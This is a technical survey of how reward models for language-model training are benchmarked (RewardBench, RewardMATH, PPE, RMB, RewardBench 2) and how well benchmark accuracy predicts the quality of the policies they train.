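The standard model in the table was an ordinary one, trained on a public dataset and not competing for a leaderboard position, yet it still lost between 9 and 21 points. Reward models can therefore be this fragile even when developers haven't tuned them to RewardBench, though tuning may make it worse.

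### RewardMATH: one right answer among ten

A reward model could also do well on the maths pairs by preferring short solutions. The correct solutions were written by people, who tend to be brief, and the wrong ones by a language model, which tends to spell out each step. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps.

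Kim and colleagues introduced RewardMATH in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) to address both the mismatch and the small number of alternatives. It uses 483 problems from MATH500, a standard set of competition questions. According to *AceMath* (2024), GPT-4 rewrote each human solution in a more typical machine style, and the reward model has to score the rewritten solution above nine wrong ones generated by various models. Kim and colleagues argued that one wrong solution is too small a sample to justify trusting a reward model on a problem.

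Some reward models had scored above 95% on RewardBench's maths pairs, but most models scored about 30% or less on the new test. Part of the difference comes from the stricter rule that the correct solution must outscore all nine wrong ones. Random guessing gets 10% under this rule, instead of 50% on pairs. If a reward model ranked the correct solution above each wrong one 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would beat all nine only 63% of the time. Under the same assumption, a score of 30% corresponds to about 87% on single pairs. In practice the errors will cluster, because all nine comparisons use the same score for the correct solution, so the accuracy on single pairs would be lower than 87%.

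Even so, the stricter rule is closer to how people use reward models. In best-of-N sampling, the correct response has to outscore every wrong one in the batch to be selected. Overrated wrong responses do even more harm in PPO, because training keeps pushing the policy toward them.

There is some evidence that RewardMATH measures mathematical understanding as well as resistance to stylistic cues. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared eight Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and found a correlation of 0.83 between how well they solved maths problems and how well they judged solutions on RewardMATH. The sample is small, though, and newer models in a family tend to improve at everything, so the correlation may partly reflect general ability.

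Later tests suggest that much of the problem came from the choice of maths pairs. *Reward Auditor* (2025) rewrote the maths items in RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 and found most reward models fairly robust on both, although RewardBench 2 exposed more weaknesses. In RM-Bench, the same model writes both the right and wrong solutions, so they have no difference in authorship that a rewrite could disturb.

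### What RewardBench's authors accepted

Lambert and colleagues had anticipated much of this criticism. They warned in their paper that most pairs don't record human preferences, that formatting in the reasoning data might give away the answer, and that developers might train on AlpacaEval or MT Bench by mistake. They also said it was unresolved how RewardBench scores relate to the performance of trained policies. Within months, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation between the two among top models.

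RewardBench had not measured how large the formatting problem was, though a simple check of which format went with which label would have found it. Its maintainers did more about contamination. They discovered the Skywork overlap themselves and published the script for other developers to use.

Several of the same researchers answered the remaining criticisms with RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues collected new prompts from people instead of reusing those from existing tests, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. Researchers still use the original, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on both.

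## 2024 to early 2025: whether accuracy predicts the trained model

Lambert and colleagues had left open whether a higher RewardBench score means a better policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains why it is hard to find out by training policies, even apart from the cost. The outcome depends on the algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of computation as well as on the reward model, so a bad policy doesn't prove that the reward model was bad. If people judge the final policy, they may miss the same errors they missed when labelling the preference pairs.

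Between mid-2024 and early 2025, several groups tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how good the policy trained with it will be. Their results range from a fairly strong positive link to a negative one, partly because they trained and evaluated their policies differently.

### Four reward models, one policy

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained two reward models at each of two sizes, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one on UltraFeedback alone, a set of about 61,000 machine-labelled pairs, and the other on a larger mixture of datasets. They then used each reward model to train Tülu 2 13B with PPO on the UltraFeedback prompts. They scored each resulting policy by its average across 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Tülu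 2 13B averaged 56.8 before PPO.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and AlpacaEval 2 is a chat test judged by a language model. The best-of-16 gains cover only the tests that require long answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the PPO averages.

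The reward models' RewardBench scores span 18.8 points, while the policies' averages span only 1.2. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst policy. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). The correlation with the PPO averages is −0.8 for RewardBench and 0.4 for best-of-16. Both correlations are weak evidence because there are only four reward models and the policies differ so little.

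Two details complicate the comparison. The mixture includes PRM800K, which is also the source of RewardBench's maths pairs, so this overlap may have raised the mixture models' scores. The runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models also used a weaker KL penalty, so reward model size wasn't the only difference between runs.

The choice of preference data mattered far more in the same project. Training the policy with DPO on 14 different datasets gave averages from 51.5 to 61.0.

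Better reward models did help when the researchers targeted one skill. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, both 70-billion-parameter reward models produced large gains on GSM8K, with the best result rising from 46% to 62%. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model did worse with maths prompts than with the UltraFeedback prompts it was trained on. An average over 11 tests can hide this kind of difference.

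### Ten reward models with known amounts of error

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, got many more comparisons by treating each of ten reward models in turn as the "gold" standard and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it. They trained all ten from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same pool of about 105,000 preference pairs, but swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a different share of the pairs for each model. The ten reward models and ten trained policies gave 90 gold-proxy combinations.

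A proxy's accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs it ordered the same way as the gold model. To measure the outcome, Wen and colleagues compared the policy trained on the proxy with the policy trained on the gold model itself:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J^*(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J^*(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J^*$ is a policy's average gold score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. They call the result the normalised drop ratio. Suppose the starting policy averages 1.0, the gold-trained policy 5.0 and the proxy-trained policy 4.0. The ratio is 3/4, so training on the proxy produced three-quarters of the improvement that gold training did. A negative ratio means that training on the proxy made the policy worse.

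They optimised Llama 3 8B Instruct on RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts in two ways: best-of-1,280 sampling, and PPO in OpenRLHF with no KL penalty.

| | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if the most accurate proxy produced the best policy, 1/2 if it produced the second best, and so on. An average of 0.517 is about what would result if the most accurate proxy always produced the second-best policy.

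Wen and colleagues call this a weak positive correlation. Accuracy can help a developer rule out a very poor reward model, but reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. Developers usually choose among candidates with similar accuracy, where the correlation helps least.

The conditions also favoured accuracy as a predictor. All ten reward models had the same architecture and training responses, their errors came from random label swaps, and the accuracy test used the same prompts as the optimisation. Wen and colleagues tried two other sources of error with best-of-N sampling, varying either the reward models' size, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, or how much of the data they were trained on. The correlation was much higher when size varied. The models trained on different amounts of data may have been too close in accuracy for it to separate good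 models from bad.

The PPO figure is also uncertain because the 90 combinations share only ten reward models. When Wen and colleagues studied the KL penalty with the same reward models, the correlation without a penalty was 0.484, not 0.610.

### Can a reward model be too accurate?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that policies trained with moderately accurate reward models performed better than those trained with the most accurate ones.

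Chen and colleagues used PPO to train policies to write long answers to factual questions, with 3,853 training examples from a dataset called QA-FEEDBACK. The policies were three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, all under a billion parameters. The reward models, based on Longformer, each scored relevance, factuality or completeness, and the amount of training varied among the reward models for each quality. A separate reward model then scored the policies' answers.

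| Quality | Accuracy of the training reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model for all three qualities and at all three policy sizes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models encouraged overfitting, while moderately accurate ones kept training stable and gave rewards better suited to the task.

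The judges are the main problem with this evidence. Each was less than a percentage point more accurate than the best reward model it assessed, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. Chen and colleagues also show the policies' results only as surface plots and list a single random seed. The best result from many noisy runs will often come from the middle of the range because the middle covers most of it.

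The explanation isn't consistent across tasks either. For T5-small, the reward model that produced the best trained model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards on factuality. Like Wen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best trained model. Their experiment doesn't establish that developers should aim for moderate accuracy, and they acknowledge that they tested only one dataset, one policy family and one reward-model architecture.

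### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Two benchmarks from October 2024 were designed to predict the trained model's performance better than RewardBench does. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, from the University of California, Berkeley, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has separate parts for human preference and correctness.

The human part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The answers came from 20 leading models. The Berkeley researchers measured each reward model's accuracy on individual votes, leaving out ties. They also compared its ranking of the 20 models with the human ranking and checked whether the reward model was overconfident.

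The correctness part uses five existing tests with automatic checks, covering general knowledge, science, maths, coding and instruction following. For each of 2,555 prompts, one of four language models wrote 32 responses. The researchers generally kept only prompts that the model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time, so that the responses included both right and wrong answers. Such answers, all from the same model, are also more like the responses a reward model scores in training than RewardBench's deliberately altered programs are.

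They scored the reward models on these responses in three ways:

- *Ranking accuracy* here covers pairs of one correct and one incorrect response.
- The *area under the ROC curve* measures how well the scores separate correct from incorrect responses. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.
- A *best-of-K curve* shows how often the top-scoring response is correct as K rises from 1 to 32. From it the researchers took the peak, the final value and the average error relative to a perfect selector.

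On the coding test, many reward models' curves fell as K grew, a sign of the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had studied.

To find out which measurements predicted the trained model's performance, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with nine reward models. For each of 8,000 prompts, the starting policy generated 16 responses. Each reward model's highest-ranked response became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a random rank that was the same for every reward model. The researchers then ran DPO on each set of pairs and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes in six days.

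| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| *No further training* | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
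| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so only the larger differences are reliable. The best and worst trained policies are 44 points apart, which on the usual scale for such ratings means that users would prefer the better one about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced a policy no better than the starting one.

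The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model had led RewardBench with a score of 93.8, but on the human votes it was less accurate than a baseline that preferred longer answers and scored 59.8%. Across the nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena results. But the researchers had picked high scorers from RewardBench, and the ranking of models with similar scores can easily come out reversed. The negative correlation is a good reason not to choose between leading models by their RewardBench scores, but it doesn't show that a reward model scoring 60 is as good as one scoring 90.

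A reward model's accuracy on individual human votes predicted the Arena results best, while its ability to rank the 20 language models had almost no predictive value. Skywork 27B had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, yet it reproduced the human ranking with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. Errors on single answers can cancel out in a ranking based on thousands of comparisons, but DPO trains on the individual comparisons.

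A reward model's scores in its weakest categories also predicted the outcome better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) uses such results to argue for leaderboards designed to find shortcomings instead of averaging scores.

The researchers report a correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the Arena results, but with nine reward models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared dozens of combinations of metric and subject on the same nine models, so the best combinations probably did well partly by luck. A new set of reward models would be a fairer test.

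The use of DPO also limits the result. The researchers sampled all the responses from the starting policy before training began, so training involved no search for new responses that the reward model would overrate. They warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model. Malik and colleagues later included PPO in their study of RewardBench 2.

### RMB and the best-of-N format

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around choosing from several responses. It covers 37 kinds of helpfulness request and 12 kinds of harmful request. Most of the prompts are real user messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Fourteen language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4 Turbo rated them on a five-point scale, which produced over 18,000 preference pairs. In a sample of 200 pairs, people agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0%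 of the harmlessness pairs.

RMB also groups responses into lists with one winner and at least two losers, and applies the same strict rule as RewardMATH, under which the winner must outscore every loser:

$$\text{BoN accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{P_i} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{win}}) > r(x_i, y_{ij}^{\text{lose}})\big].$$

$M$ is the number of lists and $P_i$ is the number of losers in list $i$. Each comparison gives 1 or 0, so a single 0 makes the product 0. If the winner scores 2.0 and the losers score 1.5, 0.3 and 2.1, the reward model gets two of the three pairs right but fails the list. Reward models scored about 17.5 points lower on the lists than on the pairs, and their list scores were more spread out.

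RMB's results differ sharply from RewardBench's. Skywork 27B came fourteenth of 19. The 13-billion-parameter mixture model from *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which had scored 79.8 on RewardBench and produced the weakest of the four policies, came eighteenth. It ordered only 56.2% of the helpfulness pairs and 54.5% of the harmlessness pairs correctly. Its low RMB scores would have been a reason to avoid it, though the project's other three reward models weren't in the test.

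A single overall score can also hide a trade-off. Among the ten best models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score for picking the most helpful response from a list (70.5%), but scored 51.8% on the harmlessness lists.

Zhou and colleagues checked RMB with best-of-5 sampling. They used reward models with a scoring head to select responses from several small language models, then scored the selected responses on outside tests of ability, helpfulness and safety. RMB's rankings of the reward models correlated positively with the results, while RewardBench's correlated poorly. Within RMB, rankings based on lists of responses usually correlated more strongly than rankings based on pairs.

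This supports RMB as a guide to best-of-N sampling, but in both the benchmark and the check, the reward model picks the best of a few finished responses. Zhou and colleagues didn't run PPO, which they considered too slow and unstable for the purpose. Their results don't show how well RMB predicts the performance of a policy that keeps changing in response to the reward.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

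*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why accuracy is not enough. It concerns *reward variance*, which is how widely a reward model's scores vary across a given policy's responses to the same prompt. The paper proves that if this variance is low under the starting policy, both the reward model's score and the true quality of the responses rise slowly during training, however accurate the reward model is. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

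The reason lies in the policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy's parameters θ. For one prompt, with $\bar r$ as the policy's average reward, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Each response pulls on the policy in proportion to how far its reward lies from the average. If all the rewards are close to the average, all the pulls are weak. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit on the gradient's size:

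$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2}.$$

The second factor depends only on the policy. The first is the standard deviation of the rewards, and accuracy appears nowhere.

Suppose a policy gives three responses equal probability. Reward model A scores them 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, and reward model B scores them 1, 0 and −1. Both rank the responses in the same order, so they have the same accuracy.

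| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.0000667 | 0.667 |
| Standard deviation | 0.00816 | 0.816 |
| Best response's probability after one step | 33.4% | 44.8% |

Model A's scores are model B's divided by 100, plus 0.99, so A's standard deviation is a hundredth of B's and its variance is a ten-thousandth. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so A's gradient is also a hundredth of B's. The last row shows one gradient step of size 1 applied directly to the three log probabilities, with the probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1.

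A KL penalty makes the difference larger. At β = 0.05, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the starting policy's odds of giving the best response rather than the middle one by 1.2 under model A and by about 485 million under model B. Model A's ideal policy hardly differs from the starting one, so longer training wouldn't remove the difference.

Variance also depends on the policy. If a policy writes the middle response 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, model B's variance falls from 0.667 to 0.02. The same reward model can therefore train one policy quickly and another slowly, and no benchmark that gives each reward model a single score can show this.

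### What normalising the rewards can fix

Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation would make A and B equivalent in the example above. Whitening the advantages and using Adam also cancel most of the difference in scale, so in practice model A would hinder training much less than its raw variance suggests.

Even after normalising over a whole batch, prompts whose scores vary widely will dominate the update over prompts whose scores hardly vary. GRPO replaces the value model with the average reward of several responses to one prompt, and usually also divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. This turns both models' scores into 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

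Normalising the scores leaves several problems. If gaps of 0.01 are only noise, normalising makes the noise as influential as a real difference in quality. Scores of 1.00, 0.99 and −1.00 become 0.71, 0.70 and −1.41, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of the first two responses is better. Normalising also can't separate identical scores. If a policy writes the same response 98% of the time, all eight samples in a group will be that response, and so get the same score, 85% of the time.

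Rescaling also can't correct a wrong ranking of responses. A reward model that scores bad responses far above good ones has high reward variance and will quickly make the policy worse.

### Separating the causes

A reward model that scores well on a benchmark can still produce a poor policy because the benchmark's responses differ from the policy's own, because accuracy ignores the size of the score gaps, or because training pushes the policy toward responses the reward model overrates. Different evidence supports each explanation.

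Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing a reward model on responses from the policy it will train, an obvious remedy for unfamiliar responses. The correlation with the PPO outcome rose from 0.610 to 0.648, but for best-of-N sampling it fell from 0.753 to 0.644.

The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. The most predictive pairs compared a mid-ranked response with a low-ranked one for best-of-N sampling, and a high-ranked response with a mid-ranked one for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO pushing the policy further, so that it soon writes mostly high-ranked responses, which the reward model has to tell apart. A test made from the starting policy's responses would contain few high-ranked responses.

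How well accuracy predicts the trained model also depends on the prompts. The correlation between accuracy and PPO results weakened steadily as Wen and colleagues replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases. For best-of-N sampling, the maths outcome had a correlation of 0.610 with accuracy on maths but only 0.244 with accuracy on code. The poor results from the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model on new prompts, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, are consistent with this.

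*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* provides the main support for the role of score gaps, since its theorem holds even for a reward model that ranks every response correctly. Chen and colleagues' results fit the theorem on two of their three tasks.

Wen and colleagues tested a different property, whether a score gap of a given size corresponds to the right probability under the Bradley-Terry formula. This calibration had almost no correlation with the PPO outcome (0.063). The result is consistent with the theorem, because a reward model can have realistic gaps on a test set and still give nearly equal scores to everything a particular policy generates. But it suggests that developers should measure the spread of scores on the policy's own responses instead of relying on a general calibration check.

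*Optimisation pressure.* The harder training pushes on the score, the more it selects for responses that the reward model overrates, as Gao and colleagues had shown with their gold reward model. Wen and colleagues worked out what to expect in the simplest case, where the proxy's score equals the gold score plus independent noise and both follow bell curves. Let $s$ be the share of the variance in the proxy's scores that comes from the gold score. Their integral for accuracy is then equivalent to

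$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi},$$

and every point gained on the proxy brings an average of $s$ points on the gold score. At 75% accuracy, $s$ is 0.5, so half of the apparent improvement is real. At 90%, about nine-tenths is.

In this simple case, a developer can predict overoptimisation from accuracy alone, and the gold score never falls. The experiments didn't always match this. Heavier best-of-N sampling caused almost no drop in the gold score when the gold standard was the reward model trained on clean labels. When the gold standard was a model trained on 15% swapped labels, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the clean-label case. The proxies' errors must have been systematic in the swapped-label case, so more of them appeared as selection got stronger.

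A KL penalty made accuracy a better predictor of the PPO outcome. When Wen and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0 to 0.05, the correlation between the two rose from 0.484 to 0.669. It fell to 0.627 at 0.10, and the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy as the penalty grew. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that with longer training, AlpacaEval results kept improving while GSM8K and instruction-following results fell.

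Some errors do no damage under this pressure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) objects that ranking accuracy treats every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, although these disagreements affect training in different ways.

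## 2025: RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025 and published the paper at ICLR 2026, whose poster page lists it as *RewardEval*. They wanted harder items and prompts that no other test had used. They also compared the benchmark's scores with results from best-of-N sampling and PPO, which Lambert and colleagues had not done for the original RewardBench.

### New prompts

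The original RewardBench took some of its prompts from public tests that developers also use to judge trained policies, so a correlation between its scores and the policies' results could partly reflect shared questions. About 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a project that collects real chatbot use with the users' consent. Malik and colleagues used classifiers to sort these prompts by quality and topic, and made sure that none overlapped with twenty widely used tests. They began with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 after checking and filtering.

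This protection weakens over time because anyone can now use the items for development. *Beyond Rubrics* uses 100 items from each of five domains to develop written guidance for its judges, then tests the judges on the rest. This is legitimate, but the paper's scores cover only 1,263 items and aren't directly comparable with scores on the full set.

### Six domains

| Domain | Items | Correct response | How the researchers labelled it |
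|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Has no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint | A program checked the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote among models, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request | GPT-4o applied a rubric, then people checked |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | The rejected responses answer altered prompts |
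| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several valid answers | The researchers checked by hand |

Every item outside Ties has one correct response and three incorrect ones. Most of the responses came from twenty language models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, so it matters that the pool is varied.

For Factuality, the researchers collected ordinary responses and responses from models told to make subtle mistakes. GPT-4o labelled each response as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the researchers dropped the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30%. Reward models were worse at spotting natural errors than deliberate ones. RM-Bench's chat items contain errors that GPT-4o was asked to insert, so they may overstate how well reward models check facts.

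Each item in precise instruction following adds a constraint to a user's prompt, such as avoiding the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji. All four responses come from the same model because, with different models, a poor answer that met the constraint might compete with an excellent one that missed it, with no clear winner. For the same reason, the researchers removed constraints that badly damage the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

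For Math, several models answered each question five times, and the most common answer became the reference. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct then graded the responses against that reference. Rounding, units and long answers made this unreliable, so the researchers verified every item themselves. For Focus, they checked the method instead of each item. One Focus prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected responses discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion, which are related but don't answer the question.

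The Safety items come from CoCoNot, an earlier collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out. Malik and colleagues left out categories in which people disagree about the right behaviour. They describe each item as one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score very well. In a third of the original RewardBench's Safety pairs, the prompt was harmless and the correct choice was to answer it. Those older results are still useful to a developer worried about a policy that refuses too much.

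### Why scores fall with four responses

As on RewardMATH, requiring the correct response to beat every incorrect one lowers scores by itself. If a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it passes an item with three incorrect responses

$$0.9^3 = 0.729,$$

or about 73% of the time. The model hasn't become any worse at telling good responses from bad ones, but its score has dropped by 17 points.

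Here too, the errors aren't independent, because all three comparisons share the correct response's score. For random guessing, the formula gives $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, but a random choice among four responses is right 25% of the time. If the scores of correct and incorrect responses follow bell curves of equal width, 90% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 78% on four-way items.

This helps explain why reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark. The first 27-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 93.8 to 75.8. If the three comparisons in each item were independent, the format alone would lower its score to about 82.5 (0.938 cubed). The format could therefore account for about 11 of the 18 points, and probably fewer, since assuming independence exaggerates its effect. Harder items must account for the rest. The format also leaves more room between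 chance and a perfect score.

### Scoring Ties

"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green. Malik and colleagues combine two checks in a weighted score, though they don't give the weights:

1. The lowest-scoring correct answer must beat the highest-scoring wrong one.
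2. The margin between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones.

In the following invented example with two reward models, the margin in the second check is the lowest score for a correct answer minus the highest score for a wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Green (correct) | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Violet (correct) | 2.4 | 1.5 |
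| Brown (wrong) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Pink (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Margin between correct and wrong | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Spread among correct answers | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Both models pass the first check, but only model A passes the second. A policy trained with model B would gain 0.3 points by changing "brown" to "violet" and another 2.5 by changing "violet" to "red", so most of the training signal would push it to say "red" every time.

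Ties is the only part of RewardBench 2 that depends on the size of score gaps, and it depends only on their relative size. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 100 wouldn't change its Ties score, so Ties can't detect the low reward variance that slows training.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each item counts for more in a smaller domain. One item in Precise Instruction Following changes the final score three times as much as one in Focus. A paper that leaves out Ties reports a different average. *Beyond Rubrics* does this because the domain doesn't suit its judges.

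### The leaders

When RewardBench 2 appeared in June 2025, the top score was 77.2, and most leading models scored below 50 on precise instruction following. A different model ranks first in the version of the paper published at ICLR.

| Model | Precise instructions | Math | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
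| LMUnit Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
| LMUnit Llama 3.1 70B | 48.8 | 71.6 | 84.6 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 97.0 | 80.5 |
| PGRM (Databricks) | 50.6 | 74.0 | 79.4 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |

The top-ranked model has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the LMUnit models ranked below it, which are language models acting as judges. Gemini's strength in Math doesn't make up for its weaker Focus and Factuality scores. The best models already score near the maximum on Safety and Focus, so they now differ more on precise instruction following and Math. Of the 21 models in the published table, 14 score below 50 on precise instruction following.

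These two domains are also among the smallest. A score near 50 on 160 items has a standard error of about 4 points. The final average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, twice the original benchmark's, so the two-point lead at the top is suggestive but not decisive. A Stanford database with item-level results for 188 models lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes to run for an 8-billion-parameter reward model on H100 GPUs and 30 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter one, whereas the original took about 12 hours on an A100.

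### What raises the score

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models, varying the starting model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The preference data came mainly from two datasets. One was the mixture behind Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's family of open language models, with about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The other was the Skywork team's selection of about 80,000 pairs.

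Among models trained from Tülu 3 8B SFT (the supervised fine-tuned version), the best one trained on Tülu data scored higher on Factuality (74.3 versus 62.9), while the best one trained on Skywork data scored higher on Focus (93.7 versus 71.3). Training on both datasets gave a higher average score than training on either alone for every starting model the researchers compared this way.

The starting model mattered about as much. When trained on both datasets, reward models built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, compared with 68.2 for those built on Tülu 3 8B SFT and 72.8 for those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All three starting models share the same pretraining, so the difference comes from their post-training. The reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is good at maths, beat even the 70-billion-parameter reward models in Math.

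The experiments also cast doubt on the usual practice of making only one pass over the preference data. The table shows average scores for Tülu 3 8B SFT trained on Tülu data.

| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

A second pass over the training data helped at the two lower learning rates but hurt at the highest. TRL's reward trainer defaults to three passes at five times the highest of those rates, so anyone training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model should probably change both settings.

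Scores on the two benchmarks were less closely related for reward models from other developers than for these 120. Malik and colleagues take this as a sign that some developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench. They say they did not adjust the new benchmark to suit their own models.

### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

For the first downstream test, Malik and colleagues had Tülu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, reasoning, knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models picked its favourite, and the researchers scored the picks. The average result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. (A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit.)

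Factuality had the strongest correlation of any domain. Math scores predicted results in maths and coding especially well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive because, according to Malik and colleagues, the seven tests don't use the skills those domains measure.

The correlation of 0.87 is high partly because of how the experiment was set up. The reward models covered a wide range of scores, and predicting that a very bad reward model will do worse than a good one is easier than ranking two good ones. The researchers also chose a fairly weak model to write the responses, after trying Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and the finished Tülu 3 8B, which got too many right. When most of the 16 responses are correct, even a poor reward model will usually pick a correct one, so a developer who samples from a strong model on similar tasks should expect a smaller benefit from a better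 reward model.

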